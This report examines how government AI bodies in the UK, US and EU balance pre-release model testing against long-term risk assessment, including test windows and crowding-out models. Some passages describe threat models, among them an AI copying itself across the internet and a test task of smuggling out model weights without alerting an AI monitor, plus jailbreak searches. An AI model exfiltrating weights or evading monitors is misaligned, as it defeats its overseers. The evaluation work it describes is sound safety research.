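# Pre-release testing and long-term risk assessment in government AI bodies

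## Government AI bodies and the work they are asked to do

Several governments run public bodies that study advanced AI, mainly frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models and decide when to release them. Governments set up the public bodies to form their own view of what the models can do and what harm they could cause, instead of relying on the companies' claims.

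Government AI bodies do two kinds of work. A pre-release test evaluates one model's capabilities or safeguards before its developer releases it to the public. Long-term risk assessment covers where AI is heading, how it could cause serious harm and what it might do to society as a whole, and is not tied to the release of any one model. If developers release models faster, requests for pre-release tests arrive more often, and long-term risk assessment may suffer. It is hard to establish whether this has happened, because none of the bodies appears to publish how its staff divide their time. However, their governments have published what they want the bodies to do. The three most important bodies are the UK AI Security Institute, the American testing center known as CAISI, and the European Union's AI Office.

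### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 14, 2025, and kept the same initials when it was renamed.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise", for Britain and for everyone else, when AI advances quickly or in unexpected ways. Read literally, this mission concerns the future, since nobody can be surprised by a model they have already measured. Ministers gave the institute the three functions of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. They expected it to "adjust its activities" within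 the mission as the field changed, so the institute's leaders could largely decide from the beginning how to balance testing and longer-term work.

The same paper gave the institute few powers. The institute is "not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for release decisions. Companies share information with it voluntarily, so an institute like this sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

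The AI Security Institute's current website lists testing AI systems "before they are released publicly" as its first task, informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments about emerging capabilities and risks second, and research into solutions third. The order may not reflect the institute's priorities, but policymakers are a real audience for its work. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* names the rest of the UK government, the US government and national security partners as the audiences the institute most wants to reach. It also describes the institute as an "independent technical partner to labs", the role in which it tests systems before release.

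The founding paper also gave the institute an assignment that was clearly long-term assessment. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit had agreed to produce a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and the institute was to provide the secretariat. The writing group, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was to synthesize existing research without making policy recommendations.

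### CAISI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the institute in June 2025 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center's third and current name and describes its current tasks. The new initials were in use by late October 2026, when they appeared in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The change is part of a wider federal switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", according to Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to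 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). Most of the center's public record still uses the name CAISI.

NIST lists six tasks for the center. The center helps write guidelines and voluntary standards. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, and it checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. It coordinates with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and it argues abroad against what the administration regards as burdensome regulation of American technology.

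NIST tells the center to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" in its evaluations. The word "demonstrable" favors dangers that testers can show in existing models. NIST also tells the center to assess "the state of international SI competition" (SI means super intelligence), and doing that well requires some view of where the technology is going. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended that CAISI and other agencies gather intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects and prioritize research on how AI systems work internally and how people can keep control of them.

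Like its British counterpart, CAISI depends on developers' consent. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 it added or renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

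President Trump opened a second channel on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework for early access. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", and public release may come later still. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work and need only consult NIST. Trump specified that the order does not authorize a licensing requirement.

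The 60 days ended on August 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House finalized the framework that month but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. It is therefore unclear how much of the new testing falls to CAISI. The administration can also act more forcefully by other routes. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, but CAISI's own list of tasks does not include that power.

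### The EU AI Office

The third body, the European AI Office, is a regulator within the European Commission's directorate-general for digital policy. The encyclopedia entry *European Artificial Intelligence Office* dates its formation to February 21, 2024. The AI Act, as quoted by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), defines the Office abstractly, as the Commission's "function" of contributing to the implementation, monitoring and supervision of AI. But the Office alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the legal category that includes frontier models.

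Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out the powers in the order in which the Office would normally use them:

1. Under Article 91, it can require a developer to hand over technical documentation and other information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, issues an alert about systemic risk. The developer must then give access, which can extend to source code.
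3. Under Article 93, it can demand changes. In the extreme case it can restrict a model's sale, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

Behind these stand fines of up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Office has held these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. That date seemed uncertain for some months while the EU was amending the Act. The Commission proposed the amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, in November 2025. They entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for such systems inside regulated products. They kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules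 and new transparency requirements* (2026) then announced that enforcement had begun.

The Omnibus also gave the Office more to do. It now has sole oversight of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes this change as central to the regulation. The Office also supervises AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, and it will receive reports of serious incidents, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those reports could help with long-term assessment if someone has time to read them together. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

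None of the three powers depends on when a model is released. The Office can evaluate a model that has been on sale for a year, and in Christoph's account, developers never have to wait for the Office before selling a model. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists the Office's tasks, which include building evaluation methods and benchmarks, deciding which models carry systemic risk, and investigating possible breaches. The same page describes a planned AI Observatory to track trends and assess AI's effects in particular sectors, though the Commission places it under its forum for promoting AI adoption, not its safety work.

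### Smaller institutes and their network

Other governments have built, or are about to build, institutes modeled on the British and American ones. Germany's National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026, to establish a German AI Security Institute, following a commitment Germany made at the 2024 Seoul summit (LawAI, 2026). The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to Christoph, they are developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation. This could in principle spare each member some duplicated testing.

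### What a pre-release test involves

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is the most detailed public account of the procedure. Staff wrote it before the institute changed its name in early 2025, so some details are probably out of date.

Before the model arrives, staff choose the risks to test for, write the tasks, set the scoring rules and draft the report, leaving the results to be filled in. They call this preregistration. It gives research directors and outside advisers time to criticize the design while no release is imminent, and it leaves as little work as possible for the test itself.

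The developer then gives the testers access to the model. The test window is the time between their first usable access and the model's release. The institute wants both the version the public will get and a "helpful only" version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses to explain how to attack a power station may still be able to do so, and the testers need to know this before someone breaks the safeguards. They also ask to train the model further on particular tasks and to discuss the company's internal results with its engineers. In the United States, developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, according to NIST.

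Secrecy also creates some work. The British testers give each major company and each exercise a code name, and they restrict information to named lists of staff.

Testers next try to get the best performance out of the model, a step called elicitation. They reword their prompts, connect the model to tools such as a web browser, and add software that lets it work through a long task in steps. If they do this badly, they will underestimate the model's abilities. They can also overestimate them by tuning their setup on the questions they will later score, so they keep practice tasks separate from test tasks. Staff can only partly plan this stage in advance, because what works differs from model to model.

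The scored tests come in tiers, with results from one tier deciding whether the next is needed:

- **Light:** automated tests across many areas. Some are question sets, which a second AI model grades against an expert's rubric. Others are hacking exercises, in which the model must find a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting.
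- **Standard:** manual work in any area where the light tests suggest a worrying increase in capability. Staff develop new ways of attacking the safeguards and read through individual successes and failures. This takes one to two weeks.
- **Elevated:** full red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and sometimes a human uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. This can take several weeks.

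Testing a model that triggered every tier could easily take more than a month. The institute described the scheme as a pilot and an ideal, and it did not know how reliably the light tests would catch a model that needed the heavier ones. This matters a good deal when time is short, because a model that wrongly passes the first tier is not tested further.

Finally, staff compare the scores with baselines from human experts, novices or earlier models, check the work and report to the developer before release. The developer may strengthen its safeguards in response or decide that no change is necessary, since the institute has no veto.

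### What long-term risk assessment involves

Long-term risk assessment has three parts, and the first is the study of trends. The AI Security Institute describes an evaluation as a snapshot of one system. Trend studies, such as the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, compare many snapshots over time to show where capabilities are heading. The tests need careful design, because if every model fails a hacking task outright, the results give no warning before the first success. Testers therefore award partial credit for incomplete solutions, or break a hard task into milestones, to see how close models are to a dangerous threshold. Pre-release tests can supply some of the data for trend studies.

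The second part, a threat model, is a step-by-step account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and what would stop it. One example in the AI Security Institute's research agenda is an AI system that copies itself across the internet. Staff who study such risks borrow methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. In fault tree analysis, for instance, an engineer starts from the accident and works backward through the combinations of failures that could produce it. For self-replication, the staff divided the ability into smaller ones and built 50 test tasks to cover them. One task tests whether a system can smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while doing a legitimate job and without alerting an AI monitor.

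Once built, tasks like these can go straight into a pre-release test. Pre-release testing also depends on threat models. Staff wrote in *Early lessons* that without them, "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks". A score on a biology exam means little until someone works out which step toward a weapon the knowledge tested would make easier. A testing program that stopped producing threat models would eventually produce results that nobody could interpret.

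The third part is systemic risk, which arises across many models, users or institutions and cannot be identified by testing one model alone. If most of a country's banks use the same AI system for fraud checks, each bank may test it and find nothing wrong, yet they could all fail on the same day. The institute's work on societal resilience addresses risks like this, which emerge as AI systems spread and interact with economic and social structures. In the founding paper, the UK government expected some research on societal impacts to draw on usage data and incident reports after release, which a week with an unreleased model cannot provide. The EU uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, as a legal label for large-scale dangers from the most advanced general-purpose models, including loss of control and help with chemical or biological attacks.

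Some work is neither pre-release testing nor long-term risk assessment. CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, for example, covered only that model and came after the company Z.ai released it in June 2026. Counting every evaluation as a pre-release test would exaggerate how much of the center's work depends on developers' release schedules.

### The mandates side by side

The published remits overlap a good deal in subject matter and differ more in what they attach to each task.

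| Body | Task | In the published remit? | Deadline | Named recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Pre-release tests | Yes | Developer's release date | The developer |
| UK AISI | Trends | Yes, through the mission to "minimise surprise" | None stated | UK and allied policymakers |
| UK AISI | Threat models | Yes, in its own research agenda | None stated | Government partners |
| UK AISI | Systemic risk | Yes, as societal impacts and resilience | None stated | Policymakers in general |
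| CAISI | Pre-release tests | Yes, for national security risks, under voluntary agreements | Developer's release date | None in the task list; agreements provide for sharing with developers |
| CAISI | Trends | Partly: foreign adoption and international competition | None stated | None stated |
| CAISI | Threat models | Partly: security weaknesses and foreign influence | None stated | None stated |
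| CAISI | Systemic risk | Not listed | None stated | None stated |
| EU AI Office | Pre-release tests | Not listed; it can evaluate models under Article 92 | None tied to release | None stated |
| EU AI Office | Trends | Yes, through the planned AI Observatory | None stated | None stated |
| EU AI Office | Threat models | Not listed; developers must address large-scale risks | None stated | None stated |
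| EU AI Office | Systemic risk | Yes, in the Act's narrower sense | None stated | None stated |

The only deadlines in the table come from companies. No government has told its testers to finish within a set number of days, and even Trump's 30 days are a maximum for early access. But a test meant to inform a release has to be finished before the release, and a developer is waiting for the result. By contrast, none of these documents sets a due date for a threat model. In the British founding paper, ministers expected the institute to keep government as a whole informed about the frontier of AI, working alongside teams such as the Central AI Risk Function in its own department, but they set no timetable.

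Public documents may understate such obligations. The British institute acknowledges that it cannot publish the full scope of its research objectives, and a minister or a security agency can commission a confidential assessment with a firm due date. The table shows how published mandates differ, which is only indirect evidence of the work researchers are assigned.

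## What crowding out means and when a release schedule could cause it

Crowding out happens when demand for pre-release tests causes a body to do less long-term risk assessment than it would have done with the same budget, mandate and leaders but fewer models to test. Comparing one year's output with the previous year's can be misleading. Suppose an institute finishes ten long-term studies one year and twelve the next, but would have finished sixteen in the second year if developers had sent it fewer models. Testing crowded out four studies in the second year, even though the institute's output grew.

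Let L(D) be the amount of long-term assessment a body would produce in a year if demand for pre-release tests were D. Crowding out is L(light demand) minus L(heavy demand), when that difference is positive. A body faces only one level of demand in any given year, so researchers can observe only one of these amounts and have to estimate the other.

### Other reasons for a lack of long-term work

Underfunding lowers L(D) at every level of demand. An underfunded institute would write few threat models even if it had no models to test. Underfunding and crowding out often occur together, because a body without spare staff has to take people off other work to run extra tests. But a bigger budget would increase long-term work in either case, so such an increase does not show that testing had crowded it out.

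A narrow mandate has a similar effect. The White House's voluntary framework, for example, is for testing models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). If the officials who run it produce nothing on a risk such as banks' dependence on a single AI system, the most likely reason is that the government didn't ask them to.

Secrecy can hide both testing and long-term assessment from outsiders, but it does not change L(D). By early September 2026, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit amid complaints that they had revealed very little about how they test frontier models (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Outsiders who count publications may therefore underestimate both kinds of work.

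A deliberate choice of priorities is the hardest to tell apart from crowding out, because crowding out also happens through people's decisions. AISI weighs several factors when it chooses research areas, and its director could reasonably conclude that tests prevent more harm than threat models do. If the director would keep the same share of staff on testing even when fewer AI models arrived, perhaps to run deeper tests, the lack of long-term work is a choice. If the director would instead move some of them back to long-term studies, testing has crowded those studies out.

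*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on September 25 that Britain's AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release. On October 11, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The two reports are only 16 days apart, which is too short for any change in long-term output to show. A year of much less pre-release testing would have been close to an experiment on what an institute does when testing demand drops. Even then, the results would have been hard to interpret, because the institute would also have lost data that it could use to study trends.

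### The argument in five premises

The claim that faster releases crowd out long-term assessment, and that this is a problem, rests on five premises:

1. Demand for pre-release tests has grown or become more urgent. A rise in the number of releases is not enough to show this, because a body can decline to test a model and a developer can decline to send it. The premise is false if a body runs about as many tests as before and gets as much notice of them.
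2. Both kinds of work use the same scarce resources, such as staff, money or computing power. Separate teams with separate budgets would be evidence against this, provided managers did not move people between them in busy periods. So would idle staff or unspent money.
3. When the two kinds of work compete, managers and staff put the one with a deadline first. A body that turned down a test to protect a long-term study would be a counterexample. The premise is also weaker wherever long-term studies have firm due dates of their own.
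4. Long-term output is lower as a result. If output per researcher held up after long stretches of heavy testing, or had already dropped before testing picked up, then testing is probably not the cause. Researchers need to allow for delay here, since a study that comes out in a busy month may be the product of a quiet year.
5. The loss matters. It matters little if universities, intelligence agencies or other institutes do the same work equally well, or if no official would have used it. The extra tests might also prevent more harm than the missing studies would have.

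Crowding out happens only if the first four premises are true, and it is a problem only if the fifth is true as well. The argument can be doubtful even if each premise is plausible. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole argument only about a 33 percent chance.

### An example in person-weeks

The premises don't specify whether "faster releases" means that developers release models more often or that they give testers less time with each one. Other things being equal, the first would leave less time for long-term assessment, while the second would leave more.

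This example uses invented figures for a body with 100 testers, any of whom can also do long-term assessment. The size is realistic, since AISI lists more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. Each tester works 44 weeks a year, for a total of 4,400 person-weeks.

The body starts with 20 tests a year at 120 person-weeks each, which takes 2,400 person-weeks and leaves 2,000 for other work. If the number of tests doubles to 40, they need 4,800 person-weeks, 400 more than the body has. Even if it abandoned all long-term work, it would have to cut each test to 110 person-weeks. To keep 2,000 person-weeks for other work, it would have to cut each test to 60.

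Now suppose that developers also shorten the test window, so that staff can put only 30 person-weeks into each test. Forty tests then take 1,200 person-weeks and leave 3,200, which is more than the body had left when it ran half as many tests. Short windows alone can therefore free time for long-term assessment. However, each test gets a quarter of the original work and may miss a dangerous capability, which may be a serious loss but isn't crowding out.

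The saving could be smaller in practice. Staff write tasks and scoring rules before a model arrives, and a shorter window does not make that any quicker. If release dates are uncertain and several models can arrive together, the body may also keep people free to test them. A test of 30 person-weeks in a two-week window occupies 15 people, so a body that wants to handle four tests at once needs 60 people on standby, even though on average fewer than two tests would be under way at a time.

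Sixty testers on permanent standby take up 2,640 person-weeks a year, although the 40 tests still need only 1,200. The testers spend the other 1,440 waiting, and the remaining 40 staff have 1,760 person-weeks for all other work.

| Invented case | Tests a year | Person-weeks per test | Person-weeks committed to testing | Person-weeks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, deep tests | 20 | 120 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
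| Twice as many, equally deep | 40 | 120 | 4,800 | 400 short |
| Twice as many, half as deep | 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Twice as many, short windows | 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| The same, with 60 testers on standby | 40 | 30 | 2,640 | 1,760 |

The standby case depends heavily on what staff do while they wait. The table counts that time as lost, but if standby staff did one-sixth as much long-term work in a waiting week as in a normal one, they would add the equivalent of 240 person-weeks and bring the total back to 2,000. A fair estimate of crowding out therefore needs to include how testers spend the weeks between tests, as well as how many tests they run.

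### The cost of broken-up weeks

Time broken up by tests may be worth less than the same amount of time in one uninterrupted block. *Managerial Allocation of Time and Effort* (Seshadri and Shapira, 2001) presents a mathematical model of this problem, in which a manager has one long-term project and several short-term jobs. The short-term jobs deteriorate when neglected, and once one falls to a critical level, the manager has to drop the project and deal with that job.

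If switching costs nothing, only the total time matters. The manager succeeds if the time left over from the short-term jobs is enough to stop the project from slipping back and to move it forward at the desired rate. Seshadri and Shapira then add a restart cost. Each interruption sets the project back by a fixed amount, because the manager needs time to recover a train of thought. Their condition for success can take this form:

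f(u + d) − fs/T ≥ d + g

Here f is the share of time left for the project, u is how fast the project improves while the manager works on it, and d is how fast it slips back otherwise. The setback from one interruption is s, the average unbroken spell of work is T, and the target rate of progress is g. The term fs/T is the rate at which interruptions set the project back, which rises as the spells get shorter, even if the total time stays the same.

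The hypothetical body with 40 short tests and nobody on standby has 3,200 person-weeks left for other work, compared with 2,000 when it ran 20 deep tests. Frequent interruptions can turn that apparent gain into a loss. If a researcher needs a week to get back into other work after each test, and the 3,200 person-weeks come in eight-week stretches, restarting takes 400 of them and leaves 2,800 useful. If they come in two-week stretches, restarting takes 1,600 and leaves only 1,600 useful.

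The regularity of interruptions also matters. Seshadri and Shapira simulated 12 rules for dividing a manager's attention, running each 400 times in five different settings. With two short-term jobs, every rule left about 80 percent of the manager's time for the project, in unbroken spells of about the same average length. But the variance in the length of those spells was about 27,000 under the rules in which the manager went back to the project as soon as no job was below its lower limit, compared with 314 when the manager took planned breaks to keep the short-term jobs in good order. If the same holds for a testing body, 40 tests on dates known months ahead would do less damage than 40 tests on short notice.

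The simulations show what follows from their assumptions, not what happens in real offices. They also describe one person who cannot hand the short-term jobs to anyone else. A body with 100 staff can let some of them work without interruption, so that only those who switch lose time restarting. Restarting may also take little time when the two kinds of work are closely related, as when a researcher tests a new model's hacking ability and then returns to a study of trends in hacking.

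### Rewards for the task that managers can measure

The arithmetic shows when time runs short, but not why long-term assessment would be the work that gets cut. One possible reason comes from an economics paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing.

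Applied to a testing body, let t₁ be the effort a worker puts into pre-release tests and t₂ the effort put into long-term assessment. The worker's personal cost of effort is C(t₁, t₂). The employer can measure testing, with some error, but not long-term work, so it pays a fixed wage plus a reward of α for each unit of measured testing. The worker adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

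C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

C₁ is the cost of a little more testing and C₂ the cost of a little more long-term work. The zero means that extra long-term work earns nothing. The worker still does some of it, because in this model people enjoy work up to a point. Solving for the effect of a larger reward gives:

change in t₂ per unit of α = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

The denominator is positive under the model's assumptions, so the direction of the effect depends on C₁₂, which measures how much harder extra testing makes extra long-term work. If the tasks compete for the same attention, C₁₂ is positive, and a stronger reward for testing reduces long-term work. In the extreme case where the worker cares only about total hours, even the smallest reward for testing draws all the effort to testing.

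A sensible government would accept some crowding out of long-term work. Each extra unit of testing displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of long-term work. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more testing and B₂ the value of a little more long-term work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward implies that the employer should reward testing only if B₁ is greater than B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, that is, only if the extra testing is worth more than the work it displaces. This condition is the fifth premise in mathematical form.

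The theory does not fit government bodies well, because civil servants are not usually paid per test. With a fixed salary, α is zero. In the extreme case above, staff then have no reason to favor either task and will divide their time as their manager asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a fixed wage when the unmeasured task is essential, even for workers who do not mind risk. If salary were the only reward, the model would predict no crowding out from incentives.

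Other incentives might take the place of money. A developer waiting for a test responds quickly when it is finished, and may mention it in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks. Where access is voluntary, a body that tests slowly might also worry that developers will stop sending it models. An institute's director would face a similar incentive if ministers judged them by the number of models tested. These incentives are plausible, but they are inferred from how the bodies work, and nobody appears to have measured how strong they are.

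The prediction also fails if testing makes long-term work easier, because C₁₂ is then negative and a reward for testing increases both testing and long-term work. This could happen, since AISI has used its own hacking tests to estimate how fast AI systems are improving. It found that the length of the tasks they can complete alone had been doubling every few months. Work on systemic risk, which a test of one model cannot reveal, probably benefits less. Pre-release testing could therefore support some kinds of long-term assessment while crowding out others.

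Better measurement would weaken the effect too. A government that set due dates for threat models and asked outside experts to judge their quality could reward threat modeling as well as testing. Dividing the work between people would also help. In another part of the model, Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and another the tasks that are hardest. Rewards for testing then cannot distract the person who writes threat models, although a director can still move that person to a test when a release is close.

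### How routine work drives out planning

An older explanation, which does not depend on rewards, is that routine work drives out planning. Herbert Simon and James March observed this in *Organizations* (1958), a founding book in the study of how organizations make decisions. A routine task comes with a procedure, and following a procedure takes less effort than deciding what to study and how. Abramowitz, discussing the same idea, says that people often start with routine tasks to clear their desks for the serious ones, but their desks never get clear.

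Simon later put more weight on urgency. *Strategy and organizational evolution* (1993) compares the problem to Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives good money out of circulation. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning*, Simon writes that short-term concerns create deadlines, which draw managers' attention away from long-range concerns. On this account, long-term assessment could be neglected even if every researcher and manager thought it more important than testing, because it can always be postponed.

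Routine work and urgent work are different, and a pre-release test involves both. The automated tests follow a fixed procedure, so they fit the 1958 observation well. But software can take over much of the most routine work, which may leave staff more time to plan. Getting the best performance out of an unfamiliar model is far from routine, so if it takes priority over planning, the reason is more likely to be the deadline than routine.

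The observation describes a tendency, which should not hold where long-term work also has deadlines or where managers protect it. For Simon, the obvious remedy is a unit that does nothing but plan and so would have "no excuse to be diverted," but he gives two reasons why this may fail. Senior managers and other divisions ask good planners for advice on short deadlines. If the unit shuts itself off to avoid these requests, it has trouble influencing anyone, because people who took no part in the planning find its results hard to understand and accept.

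When a new model arrives, testers at an AI institute may most want help from the people who write the best threat models. Some of this work also helps the threat modelers, who need to know what current systems can do. Crowding out occurs when the requests take so much of their time that they never write the next threat model. Theory alone cannot predict how often this happens, so the experience of drug regulators and intelligence agencies, which have long worked to deadlines, is a better guide.

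## How test windows and testing workloads have changed

Demand for pre-release tests, the subject of the first premise, depends on how long testers have with each model, how many models they test, and how much work it takes to test one model well. These can change in different directions, and a shorter test window may even leave staff more time for other work. The best-supported change is that each model takes more work to test than it used to. Some testers have had less time in 2026, but the published test windows do not show a steady decline. Neither the British nor the American government publishes how many models its testers examine in a year.

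### How long testers have with a model

System cards and testers' reports sometimes state how much time an outside tester had with a model. The blogger miclchen collected these statements in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with help from an AI model, and checked only some by hand, so individual figures may be wrong.

The earliest cases were long exercises on unfinished models. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, and testers had successive versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release in May 2024. OpenAI did not state how long any one expert had access. Short windows date back to at least September 2024, when METR, a third-party evaluator (a tester outside both the developer and the government), had six days to test OpenAI's o1-preview.

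The table lists cases since the start of 2025. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, are also third-party evaluators. Most of the figures come from miclchen's collection, but the last two rows draw on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and on a British government statement in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

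| Release | Model | Tester | Kind of tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Third party | About a week for most of the work |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | Third party | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | Third party | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Third party | Access four weeks before release; three weeks of testing |
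| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Government | Access 7 days before release |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Third party | Less than a week |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Third party | Two weeks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | Government | 8 days |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | Government | One week |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | Government | 3 working days |
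| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | Government | One week |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Third party | Access 12 days before release; less time for testing |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Third party | 8 days |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | UK AISI | Government | A "brief initial" window to test safeguards |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Government | Tested before release; length not stated |

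Only five of the government rows give a length of time, and all five are for Anthropic models released within just over four months. AISI's time fell from eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 to three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, but CAISI had a week with each. This is too little evidence to establish a trend. Some figures also measure the length of access, while others measure the time spent testing. For example, AISI started work on Claude Opus 4.5 eleven days before its release but tested it for eight days.

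The short windows limit what testers can do. Under AISI's scheme, automated tests take a few days, and manual work in a worrying area takes another week or two, so three working days are enough only for the automated tests. Anthropic acknowledged that it had given outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts AISI's time with that model at less than a week. It argues that testers with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix faults and repeat doubtful runs.

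METR's test windows grew during 2025, from about a week in February to four weeks for GPT-5 in August. The GPT-5 window is the only one in the table that reaches 20 business days, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Developers choose which windows to disclose, so the undisclosed ones could be longer or shorter.

Testers' accounts suggest that testing conditions got worse in 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July, some testers said they got days instead of weeks to test a model. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach the developer's usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed the voluntary system, in which testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. But Axios spoke mainly to people outside government and did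 not report how many testers had lost time, so the article is weak evidence about AISI and CAISI.

Testers can still make useful findings in a brief window. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but Anthropic says AISI made progress toward one in its brief initial test window.

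### Access outside the final window

Some testers see a model well before the final version is ready. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers' findings led to changes in the company's defenses. Early access gives testers more time than the final window suggests, but it depends on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic withheld a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI before release.

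Evaluators who get early access to a model may still lack the time to assess it. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another two days later, but gave no formal assessment. It expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the experiments, and Anthropic released the model on February 5.

Developers can also release a model in stages. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and continued testing during this preview. The preview began in late June 2026, and the model became generally available on July 9, according to Forkast. Testers therefore had up to two more weeks before the public release.

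Testing can also continue after release. CAISI's agreements with developers cover models that are already public. In 2024, AISI gave several reasons to retest a released model, such as a major update, a newly connected tool, or an outside discovery that lets users get more out of the model. Later testing makes a short pre-release window less harmful because staff can finish what they had no time for. It also adds to the total workload, since a model may need attention long after release.

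### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Of the written arrangements, Executive Order 14409 allows the longest early access, up to 30 days. The full 30 days would include at least 20 business days, whereas CAISI had only a week with Claude Opus 4.6.

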